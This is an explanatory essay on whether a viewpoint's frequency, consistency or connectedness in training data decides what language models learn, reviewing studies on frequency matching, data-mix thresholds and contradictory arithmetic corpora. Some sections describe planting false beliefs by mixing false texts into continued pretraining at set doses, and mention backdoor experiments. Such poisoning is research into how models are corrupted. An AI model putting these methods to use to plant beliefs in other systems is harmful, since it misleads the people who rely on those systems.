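# Does the consistency of a viewpoint in training data matter more than its frequency?

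## What frequency, consistency and connectedness mean in training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of human writing, including web pages, books, news articles and forum posts. The writers disagree about facts, politics, morals and taste, but a model trained on their work still tends to answer a given question one way more than another. Which view appears most often in its answers matters to anyone who relies on them, and to communities whose views are rarely published.

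Here, a stance means a position on a factual or evaluative question. Three properties of a stance in the training text might explain why a model adopts it: how often it appears (frequency), how well its statements fit together (internal consistency), and how many other subjects it relates to (connectedness).

Language models learn by predicting text, so a statement that appears more often in training data should also appear more often in their output. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call this the classic view. But most questions people ask don't appear word for word in any training document, so a model can't answer them by copying the most frequent response. A viewpoint seems more likely to shape these answers if its statements follow a consistent rule or if it is already connected to neighbouring subjects. Ordinary text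 can't separate these explanations, because widely held views probably also have more settled arguments and more links to other topics. Researchers therefore build artificial training datasets in which they vary one property and hold the others constant.

### What prediction does with disagreement

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At every position, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. Nobody labels the text as true or false. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training. In its simplest form, it applies the same procedure to a narrower set of documents, such as questions with good answers.

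The penalty that this procedure drives down is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 100 training documents ask whether a tomato is a fruit, and 70 continue with "yes" and 30 with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability q, and "no" the rest, has an average loss on that answer of

−[0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)]

The average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when q = 0.7. It is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99, where the 30 documents that continue with "no" add heavily to the loss. A model that is nearly certain of the majority answer would therefore do worse than one that gives both answers equal probability.

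The result holds for any number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) writes the loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer the probability with which it followed that context in training, which is called frequency matching. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect real models to come close to this. If a model gave its likelier outputs too much probability as a group, scaling all those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training should have removed the error by the time it settles.

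"Context" here means everything that precedes the answer. Say 30 of the 100 tomato documents come from cookbooks, and 24 of those continue with "no". After an opening that identifies a cookbook, the loss is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of 80%. After any other opening, it is lowest when the model gives "yes" about 91%. "No" is therefore the majority answer in cookbooks, even though it is a minority answer in the whole corpus. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examines how models handle the two senses of "may" (permission and possibility) and of "must". It similarly finds that the more common sense has an advantage only where the surrounding words give no clue to the meaning.

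Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, show how closely small models match the frequencies in their training data. They wrote two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, with a different university or employer in each, and continued the pretraining of four models on them. Exact frequency matching would give each answer a probability of 0.5. The two answers averaged 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.34 and 0.35 in OPT-2.7B, with the other two models in between. Each answer ranked among the top two in 74% to 89% of runs, which suggests that the models usually kept both answers rather than favoring one biography per person. The probabilities were nearly equal but below 0.5, and even models trained on only one biography per person gave its answer no more than 0.60 to 0.66.

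### Count and share

Frequency can mean either a count or a share. The count of a stance is the number of training documents that express it, and its share is the fraction of relevant documents that do. If 40 of 100 relevant documents dissent from the usual answer, the dissenting stance has a share of 40%. Adding 900 relevant documents that give the usual answer leaves the count at 40 but lowers the share to 4%. The share also depends on which documents are considered relevant, since the same 40 documents are a tiny fraction of a corpus of billions.

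Count and share affect training differently. The total loss is the sum of the losses in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. Within a context, share determines the probabilities that minimise the loss. The weight doesn't change those probabilities, but it does affect how much the model gains by reaching them, and a model with limited capacity and training will fit a common context better than a rare one. A birthday that appears in a single document has a share of 100% but a count of one, which is a poor basis for learning. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, a well-calibrated base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Experiments on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular feature, test whether count or share matters more.

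### Consistency and connectedness

"Consistency" has three easily confused meanings. It can mean that every document that takes a stance on a question gives the same answer. It can mean that one rule generates the answers to many questions. Or it can mean that the statements are logically compatible, so they could all be true at once.

The internal consistency of a stance is the degree to which its statements are compatible and follow from a common rule. Statements can have one of these properties without the other. Under the false rule "multiply, then add one", 2 × 3 is 7 and 3 × 4 is 13. Anyone who knows the rule can predict every answer, but (2 × 3) × 4 is now 29 and 2 × (3 × 4) is 27, which breaks the associative law of multiplication. The birthdays of ten strangers are compatible, but no rule connects them. A false answer that comes from one rule applied throughout is called a coherent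 error, rather than a random one.

Cross-domain connectedness is the number and variety of other subjects in which a stance appears or has consequences. The multiplication rule is highly consistent but matters mainly to arithmetic, while distrust of public institutions is less consistent but bears on vaccines, elections, banking and schools. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found some evidence of such links by fine-tuning a small model on American survey answers about one topic and testing it on others. Nearly every pairing of topics brought the model closer to public opinion. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Part of this effect may come from overlap between topics, since questions filed under religion, for instance, also cover politics.

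### One corpus, four kinds of dissent

A toy corpus can separate frequency from consistency and connectedness. An invented town has ten kinds of things to give away, such as council flats, nursery places and allotments, but too few of each. For each kind, ten documents say who should get one. Six always give the usual answer, which is that the first to apply should get it. The other four dissent, so the share of dissent stays at 40% while its character changes.

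In corpus (a) the four dissenters disagree with one another. For the flat, one names the largest family, another the oldest applicant, a third the highest bidder and the fourth the winner of a draw. In corpus (b) they agree on each question but apply no single principle across the questions, giving the flat to the largest family, the allotment to the oldest applicant and the nursery place to the winner of a draw. In corpus (c) they always apply the principle of greatest need, so the flat goes to the applicant with nowhere to live and the allotment to the one with no garden. Corpus (d) is the same as (c), except that every dissenting document opens with the name of the Alder Group. An eleventh question, about who should get a donated bicycle, appears in no document.

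| Corpus | Ten known questions, no name in the prompt | Eleventh question, no name in the prompt | With "Alder Group" at the start of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dissenters all differ | 60% usual answer, 10% for each of four others | Usual answer likeliest; the dissent has no definite content | The name never occurred, so it gives no guidance |
| (b) Dissenters agree on each question | 60% usual, 40% one rival | As in (a) | As in (a) |
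| (c) Dissenters follow one principle | 60% usual, 40% one rival | 60% usual, 40% greatest need, if the model has learned both rules | As in (a) |
| (d) As (c), with a name | Usual answer every time, under strict matching | Usual answer, by extension | Greatest need every time, by extension on the eleventh question too |

Corpora (b) and (c) produce identical probabilities on the ten known questions, because the frequency of each answer already determines its probability. The principle can only make a difference on the bicycle question, where frequency matching gives no answer and the model has to generalise. Models can generalise like this in at least some settings. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on scattered examples could put the hidden information behind those examples into words and use it in new tasks.

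Joshi and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches the eleventh question. They trained a small model on equations, each labelled with its supposed author, or agent. Each of the four opera symbols had a true and a false interpretation. Three agents appeared with all four operators, and four others with only three. When each fully observed agent was either always truthful or always untruthful, the model in turn answered truthfully for a truthful agent on the operator it had never seen that agent use, and falsely for an untruthful one. When each fully observed agent was truthful about a different pair of operators, the model no longer generalized this way, and even gave false answers for an agent that had been truthful on all three of its operators. Besides one agent's consistency, the model therefore needed other agents whose behaviour showed that truthfulness on three operators goes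 with truthfulness on the fourth.

The Alder Group's name changes the context in which its answers appear. A prompt that opens with the name matches only dissenting documents. The bare question in corpus (d) matches only the six unnamed documents, so under strict frequency matching a model asked that question would never give the need-based answer, even though 40% of the corpus expresses it. If the group left its name off half its documents, two of the eight unnamed documents on each question would dissent, and the model would give the need-based answer 25% of the time. If the name were printed after the answer, the bare question would still produce a 60 to 40 split.

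Labels affect real models in this way too, though less strictly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain before its text. A model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3% on ten ability tests when the label was missing, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. Using unlabelled text for the last tenth of training removed the deficit. Random strings worked as well as the domains, so a label can work by grouping documents even if its words mean nothing. These tests measured ability, however, and labels might affect opinions differently.

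The best evidence on opinions comes from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to predict how a named group, such as Southerners or Republicans, would answer a survey question, as a distribution over the possible answers. On unseen topics, the gap between predicted and actual answers was 32% to 46% smaller than with the best alternative method. In a check on education levels, the output changed with the group named in the prompt, even for groups absent from the fine-tuning data. The base model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning. This suggests that naming a group steers a model's answers once training has linked group names to answers.

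### What counts as taking up a stance

Researchers measure several different outcomes, and a stance can do well on one and poorly on another. The least demanding is recall, which is whether the model can produce the answer at all. A model's first choice between two conflicting answers often depends on how the prompt is worded. When Pham and colleagues reworded their prompts five ways, GPT-2 XL gave each answer as its first choice at least once for 48.6% of the people it was asked about, and the other three models did so for 65% to 69%.

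Probability is a finer measure, but the result depends on what the researcher compares. In corpus (a), the usual answer appears 60% of the time and each rival 10%. If a model only copies these frequencies and the researcher compares the usual answer with one rival, the usual answer gets 86% of their combined probability, which looks like a strong preference. Krestnikov (2026) avoids this problem in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a study of contradictory arithmetic, by first adding up the probabilities of all possible false answers.

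A model has a stated belief in a claim if it treats the claim as true when someone asks about it or argues against it. Different tests of belief can give different results. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies false facts taught through machine-written documents, reports that writing those documents in layman's language weakened belief on some tests, particularly one that gives the model technical descriptions.

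Default behaviour is what the model does when the prompt gives no special instruction. A stance with a 40% share can disappear here, because a system that always picks the most likely answer turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses the term majority-default collapse for the concentration of probability on one option when people are divided. Such division is common. In one international survey collection, no answer exceeded 60% in 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs. Training after pretraining can add to the effect. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), supervised fine-tuning reproduced the spread of beliefs in the data, but a widely used method that trains on people's preferences between pairs of answers then skewed it.

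A stance may also govern behaviour in only one context, as the Alder Group's does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats answering faithfully for a named group and reproducing the overall spread of opinion as separate aims that need separate evidence. Beliefs trained to apply only in some contexts may also be less robust. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to accept a false fact only when the prompt states it gave up the belief more easily than models trained to believe one outright, when a user pushed back over several turns. But the conditional models were trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact and the others on 10,000, so the number of documents may explain the difference as much as the conditional training does.

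## What repetition alone teaches a model

Most of the evidence on frequency concerns plain facts. A question about a plain fact has one right answer, and a researcher can search the training text to see how often the fact appears.

### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, the largest model they tested this way, has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't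 simply harder. To test for cause, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had supported, but barely changed on the rare ones, which the original model had mostly got wrong anyway.

The count is a rough measure of repetition, though. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. The rest just mentioned both names. A high count therefore reflects both how often the text repeats a fact and how many other subjects involve the two names. The second is closer to connectedness.

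Later studies found the same pattern with other counts and newer models. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked mentions of people, places and things instead of matching strings of letters, and its models again recalled frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the link across languages early in pretraining, and it strengthened over time. In *NanoKnow* (2026), accuracy was more than twice as high for frequent answers as for rare ones, and frequent answers kept an advantage even when the prompt supplied the evidence. The timing of repetitions may matter as well as their number. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts during pretraining. Each exposure made a fact slightly more probable, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

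Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. The scores followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million, at least in the middle of the curve. Each tenfold increase in works added about 0.08 to the score. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22 in the Llama family of models. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. These are correlations, however, and S is only a stand-in for the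 training text. A larger literature also contains more distinct facts, so S mixes repetition with breadth.

### Words that appear together

A model can also give a wrong answer because that answer often appears with the subject in its training data. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, examined the errors of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In 38% of them, the word it gave appeared with the subject in more training documents than the right answer did. For example, it answered that Google owns Bell Labs. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while Nokia, the right answer, appears with it in 1,744. Such cases accounted for 15% of errors when the right answer was the word that appeared second most often with the subject, and 85% when it ranked around 64th.

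Picking the answer that appeared most often with the subject from a list of plausible answers got about 60% of the facts right, which matched GPT-J's accuracy. Larger models and fine-tuning raised accuracy, but facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together remained the hardest.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how much of the link between word counts in training data and a model's answers is causal. They studied BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, and compared closely matched cases instead of retraining it. A word was about 19 percentage points more likely to be BERT's answer if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training data. It was only 3 to 4 points more likely if the training data contained the exact test sentence with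 that word filled in. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the word counts and the answers.

Some of their prompts negated the sentence, and BERT still completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". This is a problem for anyone counting support for a disputed view, because a text that denies a claim uses much the same words as one that asserts it. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact itself, and that they represent word co-occurrence and facts differently. Repetition can therefore teach a model that two things go together without teaching it how they are related.

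### False statements by the dose

Those studies mostly concern facts that a model either picked up or missed. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether repetition could override very widely known facts. They used four models from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose one plausible false answer for each fact, such as "okapi" instead of "zebra" for the striped relative of the horse, or "ball" instead of "puck" for the object used in hockey. Texts in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, social media, forums and academic papers then presented the false answer as true. The researchers continued pretraining the models on texts about 52 such items, with the false texts making up 10%, 50%, 90% or all of the examples.

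When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the planted answer to 21% to 28% of the questions. At 50%, most of them did so more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or more, they did so 79% to 91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant at every dose, while the 7-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer most often when nearly all the text was false. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the dose rose, which suggests that the models were switching answers and not just becoming confused. The doses did not include zero, so some of the errors at 10% may be mistakes that models this small would have made anyway.

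The researchers also looked for changes beneath the printed answer. They measured belief as the difference between two log-probabilities:

ΔLL = log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer)

A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one. The measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it favours shorter answers. This gives the true answer, "migraine", an advantage over the false answer, "cluster headache", so the change in the value during training is more informative than its sign alone.

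A second technique, the logit lens, shows where in the model the preference changes. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and the logit lens converts the intermediate result at each layer into scores for possible next words. On the zebra question, the retrained model still favoured "zebra" in the early layers and switched to "okapi" at layer 9. On the fastest animal, its early preference for "cheetah" weakened gradually, and it switched to "tiger" only after about layer 26. These two cases suggest that some trace of the original facts survived, although Churina and colleagues describe the facts as overwritten.

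The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a check of ten formats, prompts to complete a sentence or return structured data produced the false answer when only 10% of the text was false. The plain question and a paraphrase of it produced that answer only when all the text was false. A single flip rate therefore misses much of the variation in how robust a model's belief is.

The experiment varied how often false texts about the puck appeared, but they all made the same claim, that it was a ball. Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments test falsehoods that disagree with one another, which this experiment didn't do.

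### Why a rare source may teach nothing

A 10% dose was enough to change some answers about 52 items, but in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn almost nothing from a source that makes up 25% of its training mix. They wrote biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of these facts when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix. Its recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many people, recall stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share.

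Longer training didn't remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. The repetition didn't help while web text competed for the same limited capacity.

Gu and colleagues compare dividing a model's limited capacity to packing a knapsack. Suppose that each biographical fact appears once per million tokens. Using one bit of capacity to store part of a fact then reduces loss by one bit per million tokens. If using that capacity for patterns in web text would reduce loss by three bits, an ideal learner uses it there. But the learner stores the most useful web patterns first, so each additional bit used for web text helps less. In a larger model, the next bit may reduce loss by only half a bit, so it is better used for the biographies. Because the biographical facts are all equally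 common, they all become worth learning at the same model size. Raising the biographies' share of the training mix has a similar effect, since each fact becomes more frequent and web text counts for less.

This reasoning gives a threshold for a single fact. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size M, with exponent α, then the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

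The researchers measured α at about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. Experiments with biographies of varying frequency gave 1.152, fairly close to the prediction. With the experimental exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The researchers found a similar relationship in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common each fact was.

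The threshold also explains why a small dose worked in *Layer of Truth*. Those texts repeated a few dozen claims, while the biographies covered more than a million separate facts. Repeating fewer texts more often can help, even if it means discarding the rest. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated them more often, the larger model's recall rose from near zero to 24%. With 56% of the biographies, recall reached 40%. With 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely, and recall fell back to near zero.

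Minority sources may face the same trade-off. A small model could learn less from a community that writes a little about many subjects than from one that repeats a few points. But the biographies are an extreme case, because facts about one invented person don't help a model predict facts about another. A model might need to store a principle only once even if it applies to many questions, and each use of the principle would add to its frequency. Rules still have thresholds, though. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points, using new numbers each time. Real sources also mix common and rare claims, so a model would probably learn a source's claims at different shares of the training data instead of all at once.

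### Three consistent writers and an inconsistent majority

Frequency creates a different problem when statements depend on one another. Suppose three people write about a river and its beach. Let p be "the river is polluted" and q be "the beach should close".

| Statement | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: the river is polluted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If p then q: if the river is polluted, the beach should close | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
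| q: the beach should close | Yes | No | No | No |

Each writer is consistent. Ben thinks the river is polluted but that this is no reason to close the beach, while Cleo thinks pollution would be a reason to close it but that the river isn't polluted. Yet the majority positions are that the river is polluted, that a polluted river means the beach should close, and that the beach should stay open. These can't all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It requires at least three linked statements, since a majority can't accept both a claim and its negation.

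A model that matches frequencies would give the three statements probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These probabilities are reasonable, because a reader who thought each writer was equally likely to be right would assign the same ones. The contradiction appears only when a system picks the most likely answer to each question separately.

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether models run into this problem. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author held a consistent ranking of some objects, which can be pictured as tennis players sorted by height, and wrote short texts in an artificial language about who was taller than whom. The researchers trained a new model on each society's texts, then hid the word for "taller" or "smaller" in a single sentence and measured the probability the model gave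 each word.

When more than two thirds of the authors could express a view on a sentence, the model's probability was typically within 0.10 to 0.15 of their vote. The gap was much wider when few authors could. Some models violated up to a fifth of the constraints that make a ranking consistent (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C). Models tended to violate more of these constraints when their authors' combined votes also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54.

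Their definition of a violation is strict. Given three statements that can't all be true, a violation occurs whenever the model's degrees of belief in the two it believes least add up to more than 1. The majority positions about the river each have a probability of 2/3, so they would count as a violation even though those probabilities are coherent. The result shows that models often favour statements that can't all be true, but not that their probabilities are incoherent.

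Further training on the models' own writing reduced the problem. Betz and Richardson prompted each model with statements it already favoured, then trained it on the text it produced, which often stated what followed from those statements. In one group of societies, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Extra training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. But the artificial language could express only rankings, so they leave open how much of the inconsistency in ordinary language models has this cause.

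A model can treat two equivalent statements of the same fact as separate facts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared statements with their logically equivalent inversions. Models recognised a fact more readily when its subject was common in the training text and its object rare than when the same fact was stated the other way round.

### Learning authors instead of separate claims

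A model can avoid the dilemma if it learns which claims belong to the same writer. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) demonstrated this with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article had a single writer, whom it did not identify. After training on 10,000 articles, a small model wrote new ones that matched the three types of writer in nearly equal numbers. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of writer from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy.

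The model's articles still contradicted one another because it had learned all three types of author rather than a single view of the world. About a third of its output imitated the inconsistent authors. A model that learns whole authors therefore gives consistent answers only when it imitates a consistent author.

In the river example, the same model could therefore be consistent within a conversation and inconsistent across several. Suppose it begins a text by stating that the river is polluted. That rules out Cleo and leaves Ada and Ben equally likely. If it next writes that pollution is a reason to close the beach, only Ada fits, so the text should conclude that the beach should close. If each question comes in a separate conversation, the model has no earlier answer to build on, so it can give the majority answer each time and contradict itself.

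Each of Betz and Richardson's texts also had a single author, so their models could have learned which claims go together. But the researchers tested each sentence alone, with no clue to its author, and the models' answers were close to an average of all the authors' views.

A model can escape the dilemma only if its training documents include several linked claims by the same writer. If Ada, Ben and Cleo published every claim in a separate anonymous note, nothing in the text would show who believed what. The prompt also has to hint at whose view to continue. Ordinary questions may do this slightly through their style or assumptions. Joshi and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal state of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, as it read a question. Before Alpaca had written a word, the classifier could predict whether its answer would be truthful better than chance,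 but far from reliably. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Labelling authors in the training text can also help, but the model that Gao and colleagues trained only on labelled documents did worse without the labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar problem with artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden source from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. People often give chatbots this kind of prompt, a short question with no label.

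## Experiments that hold frequency fixed and vary consistency

Krestnikov tested whether consistency matters when frequency stays the same. In the main experiments, half of the training solutions to a set of mathematics problems were wrong, and the experiments were designed to vary only whether the wrong answers followed a rule. If frequency alone decided what a model learns, the model would assign half of the probability to the correct answer whether or not the errors followed a rule.

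The first version of the study reported a large advantage for correct answers over random errors. Much of that advantage came from the way Krestnikov measured it, and the latest version withdraws several of the original claims. Older research on mislabelled images helps explain what went wrong.

### Why random errors do little harm

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using data with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network recognised 91% of new digits. On a harder set of photographs, with ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy was 85%.

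The label counts explain much of this. Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so out of every 101 labels, about 11 gave the correct digit and about 10 gave each of the nine wrong digits. The correct label was still slightly more common than any single wrong one, which is enough for a network that picks the most likely label. In another test, Rolnick and colleagues biased the errors toward particular wrong digits, and accuracy stayed high until the favoured wrong label was about as common as the correct one.

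The number of clean examples mattered as well as their share. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate noisy labels because training averages its adjustments over a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make the networks more tolerant, which fits this explanation.

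Language models benefit from scattered errors too, but the benefit depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model draws its answers with the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers, and at 0 the model always gives the most likely one. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on an expert who sometimes answers at random can outperform that expert if the temperature is low enough. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) tested this with simulated experts who each made different factual errors. Even when each expert covered only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level. The model gave correct answers little more probability than their share of the experts' answers, but the remaining probability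 was split among many different errors, so the correct answer was usually still the most likely one.

When the correct answers follow a rule, a network can learn it even if many of the training answers are wrong. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, with 35% of the training answers corrupted. Large enough networks memorised the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly. When training also penalised large parameter values, the networks gave correct answers even to problems that had a wrong answer in training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks could recover the rule internally when about 80% of the labels were noise, although the pressure to fit the noisy labels suppressed it.

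Errors can therefore rank below the correct answer either because their probability is split among many forms or because the model gives them less total probability than their share of the training data. An experiment that records only the model's top answer can't distinguish these two causes. Neither can one that measures only overall loss, such as *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), which found that random noise had a minor effect on the pretraining loss of GPT-2 models. That study also used statistical noise rather than false statements.

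### Two kinds of wrong mathematics

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears in the training corpus with two worked solutions, one correct and one wrong. In one, the task is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15.

A random error replaces a step with a plausible but incorrect result, such as 2x + 11 on the last line. The mistake can't be predicted from the problem. A coherent error applies the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of its type. This rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the solution predictably ends with 2x + 5.

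In a second version of the corpus, each text gives only one solution, which is right or wrong. The first version is called the paired corpus here, and the second the unpaired corpus. The main models had between 3.5 and 86 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model, but Krestnikov trained them from scratch, so their only knowledge of mathematics came from the contradictory corpus. Each condition usually had four training runs, with different random starting points.

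### Adding up every possible wrong answer

The original measure was pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives the correct solution to a problem a higher probability than a wrong one. A related measure is the correct solution's share of the two solutions' combined probability.

Both measures exaggerate the preference when errors take many forms, as they would for the toy corpus in which the dissenters all differed. If a model can't remember which of five wrong answers appeared in training, frequency matching gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The correct answer then has 83% of the combined probability when paired with any one wrong answer, and pair accuracy on such problems is 100%. If the errors had followed one rule, the single wrong answer would also have 50%, and the apparent preference would vanish even though the correct answer's probability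 hadn't changed.

The latest version therefore uses the aggregate share:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for that problem. In the example, the aggregate share is 50% for both kinds of error. When correct and wrong solutions are equally common in the training data, a value above 50% means that the model favors correct answers more than their frequency alone would predict.

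At 86 million parameters, the correct answer held 59.0% of the probability against the random errors combined in the paired corpus. Against a single wrong answer, it held 77.6%, and pair accuracy was 87.4%. These two pairwise measures exaggerate the distance from 50% by factors of about three and four. Vote-splitting can't explain the remaining nine points, which are a real advantage. The unpaired corpus gave nearly the same share at this size, 59.4%.

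| Correct answer, % | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, paired corpus, pair accuracy | 72 | 84 | 89 | 87 |
| Random errors, paired corpus, aggregate share | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Random errors, unpaired corpus, aggregate share | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Coherent errors, unpaired corpus, aggregate share | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

The coherent false rule did almost as well as the correct one. It did slightly better in the smallest models because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which gave them an advantage. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the correct share in the unpaired corpus was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

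The low figures for random errors in the paired corpus don't show that small models prefer falsehood. A model that hasn't mastered the mathematics puts a little probability on many wrong answers, and the aggregate share adds all of it up. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related set of problems with no false solutions. The correct share, which should then have been 100%, was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for the truth that this measure doesn't detect.

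The models' written answers also differed between the two conditions. At temperature 0, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on coherent ones. For the smallest models, the figures were 31.1% and 20.8%. Vote-splitting may explain some or all of this gap, because when wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can rank first without gaining any probability. Someone who sees only the model's top answer still gets a correct one more often after training on random errors. The gap varied by task and was widest for factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%, while no model at these sizes got multi-step arithmetic right.

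### Claims that did not survive better measurement

The first version presented as especially revealing an experiment in which Krestnikov gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Each rule was simple, but nothing in the problem showed which one would apply. In models with 3.5 million parameters, pair accuracy rose from about 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. A second false rule seemed to be enough to restore a preference for the truth.

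The aggregate share showed no such jump. It was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, then fell to 38.7% with ten. The extra rules spread the probability of error over more answers, so each wrong answer was less likely to outrank the correct one. The fall at ten rules is hard to interpret because models this small assign some probability to wrong answers anyway.

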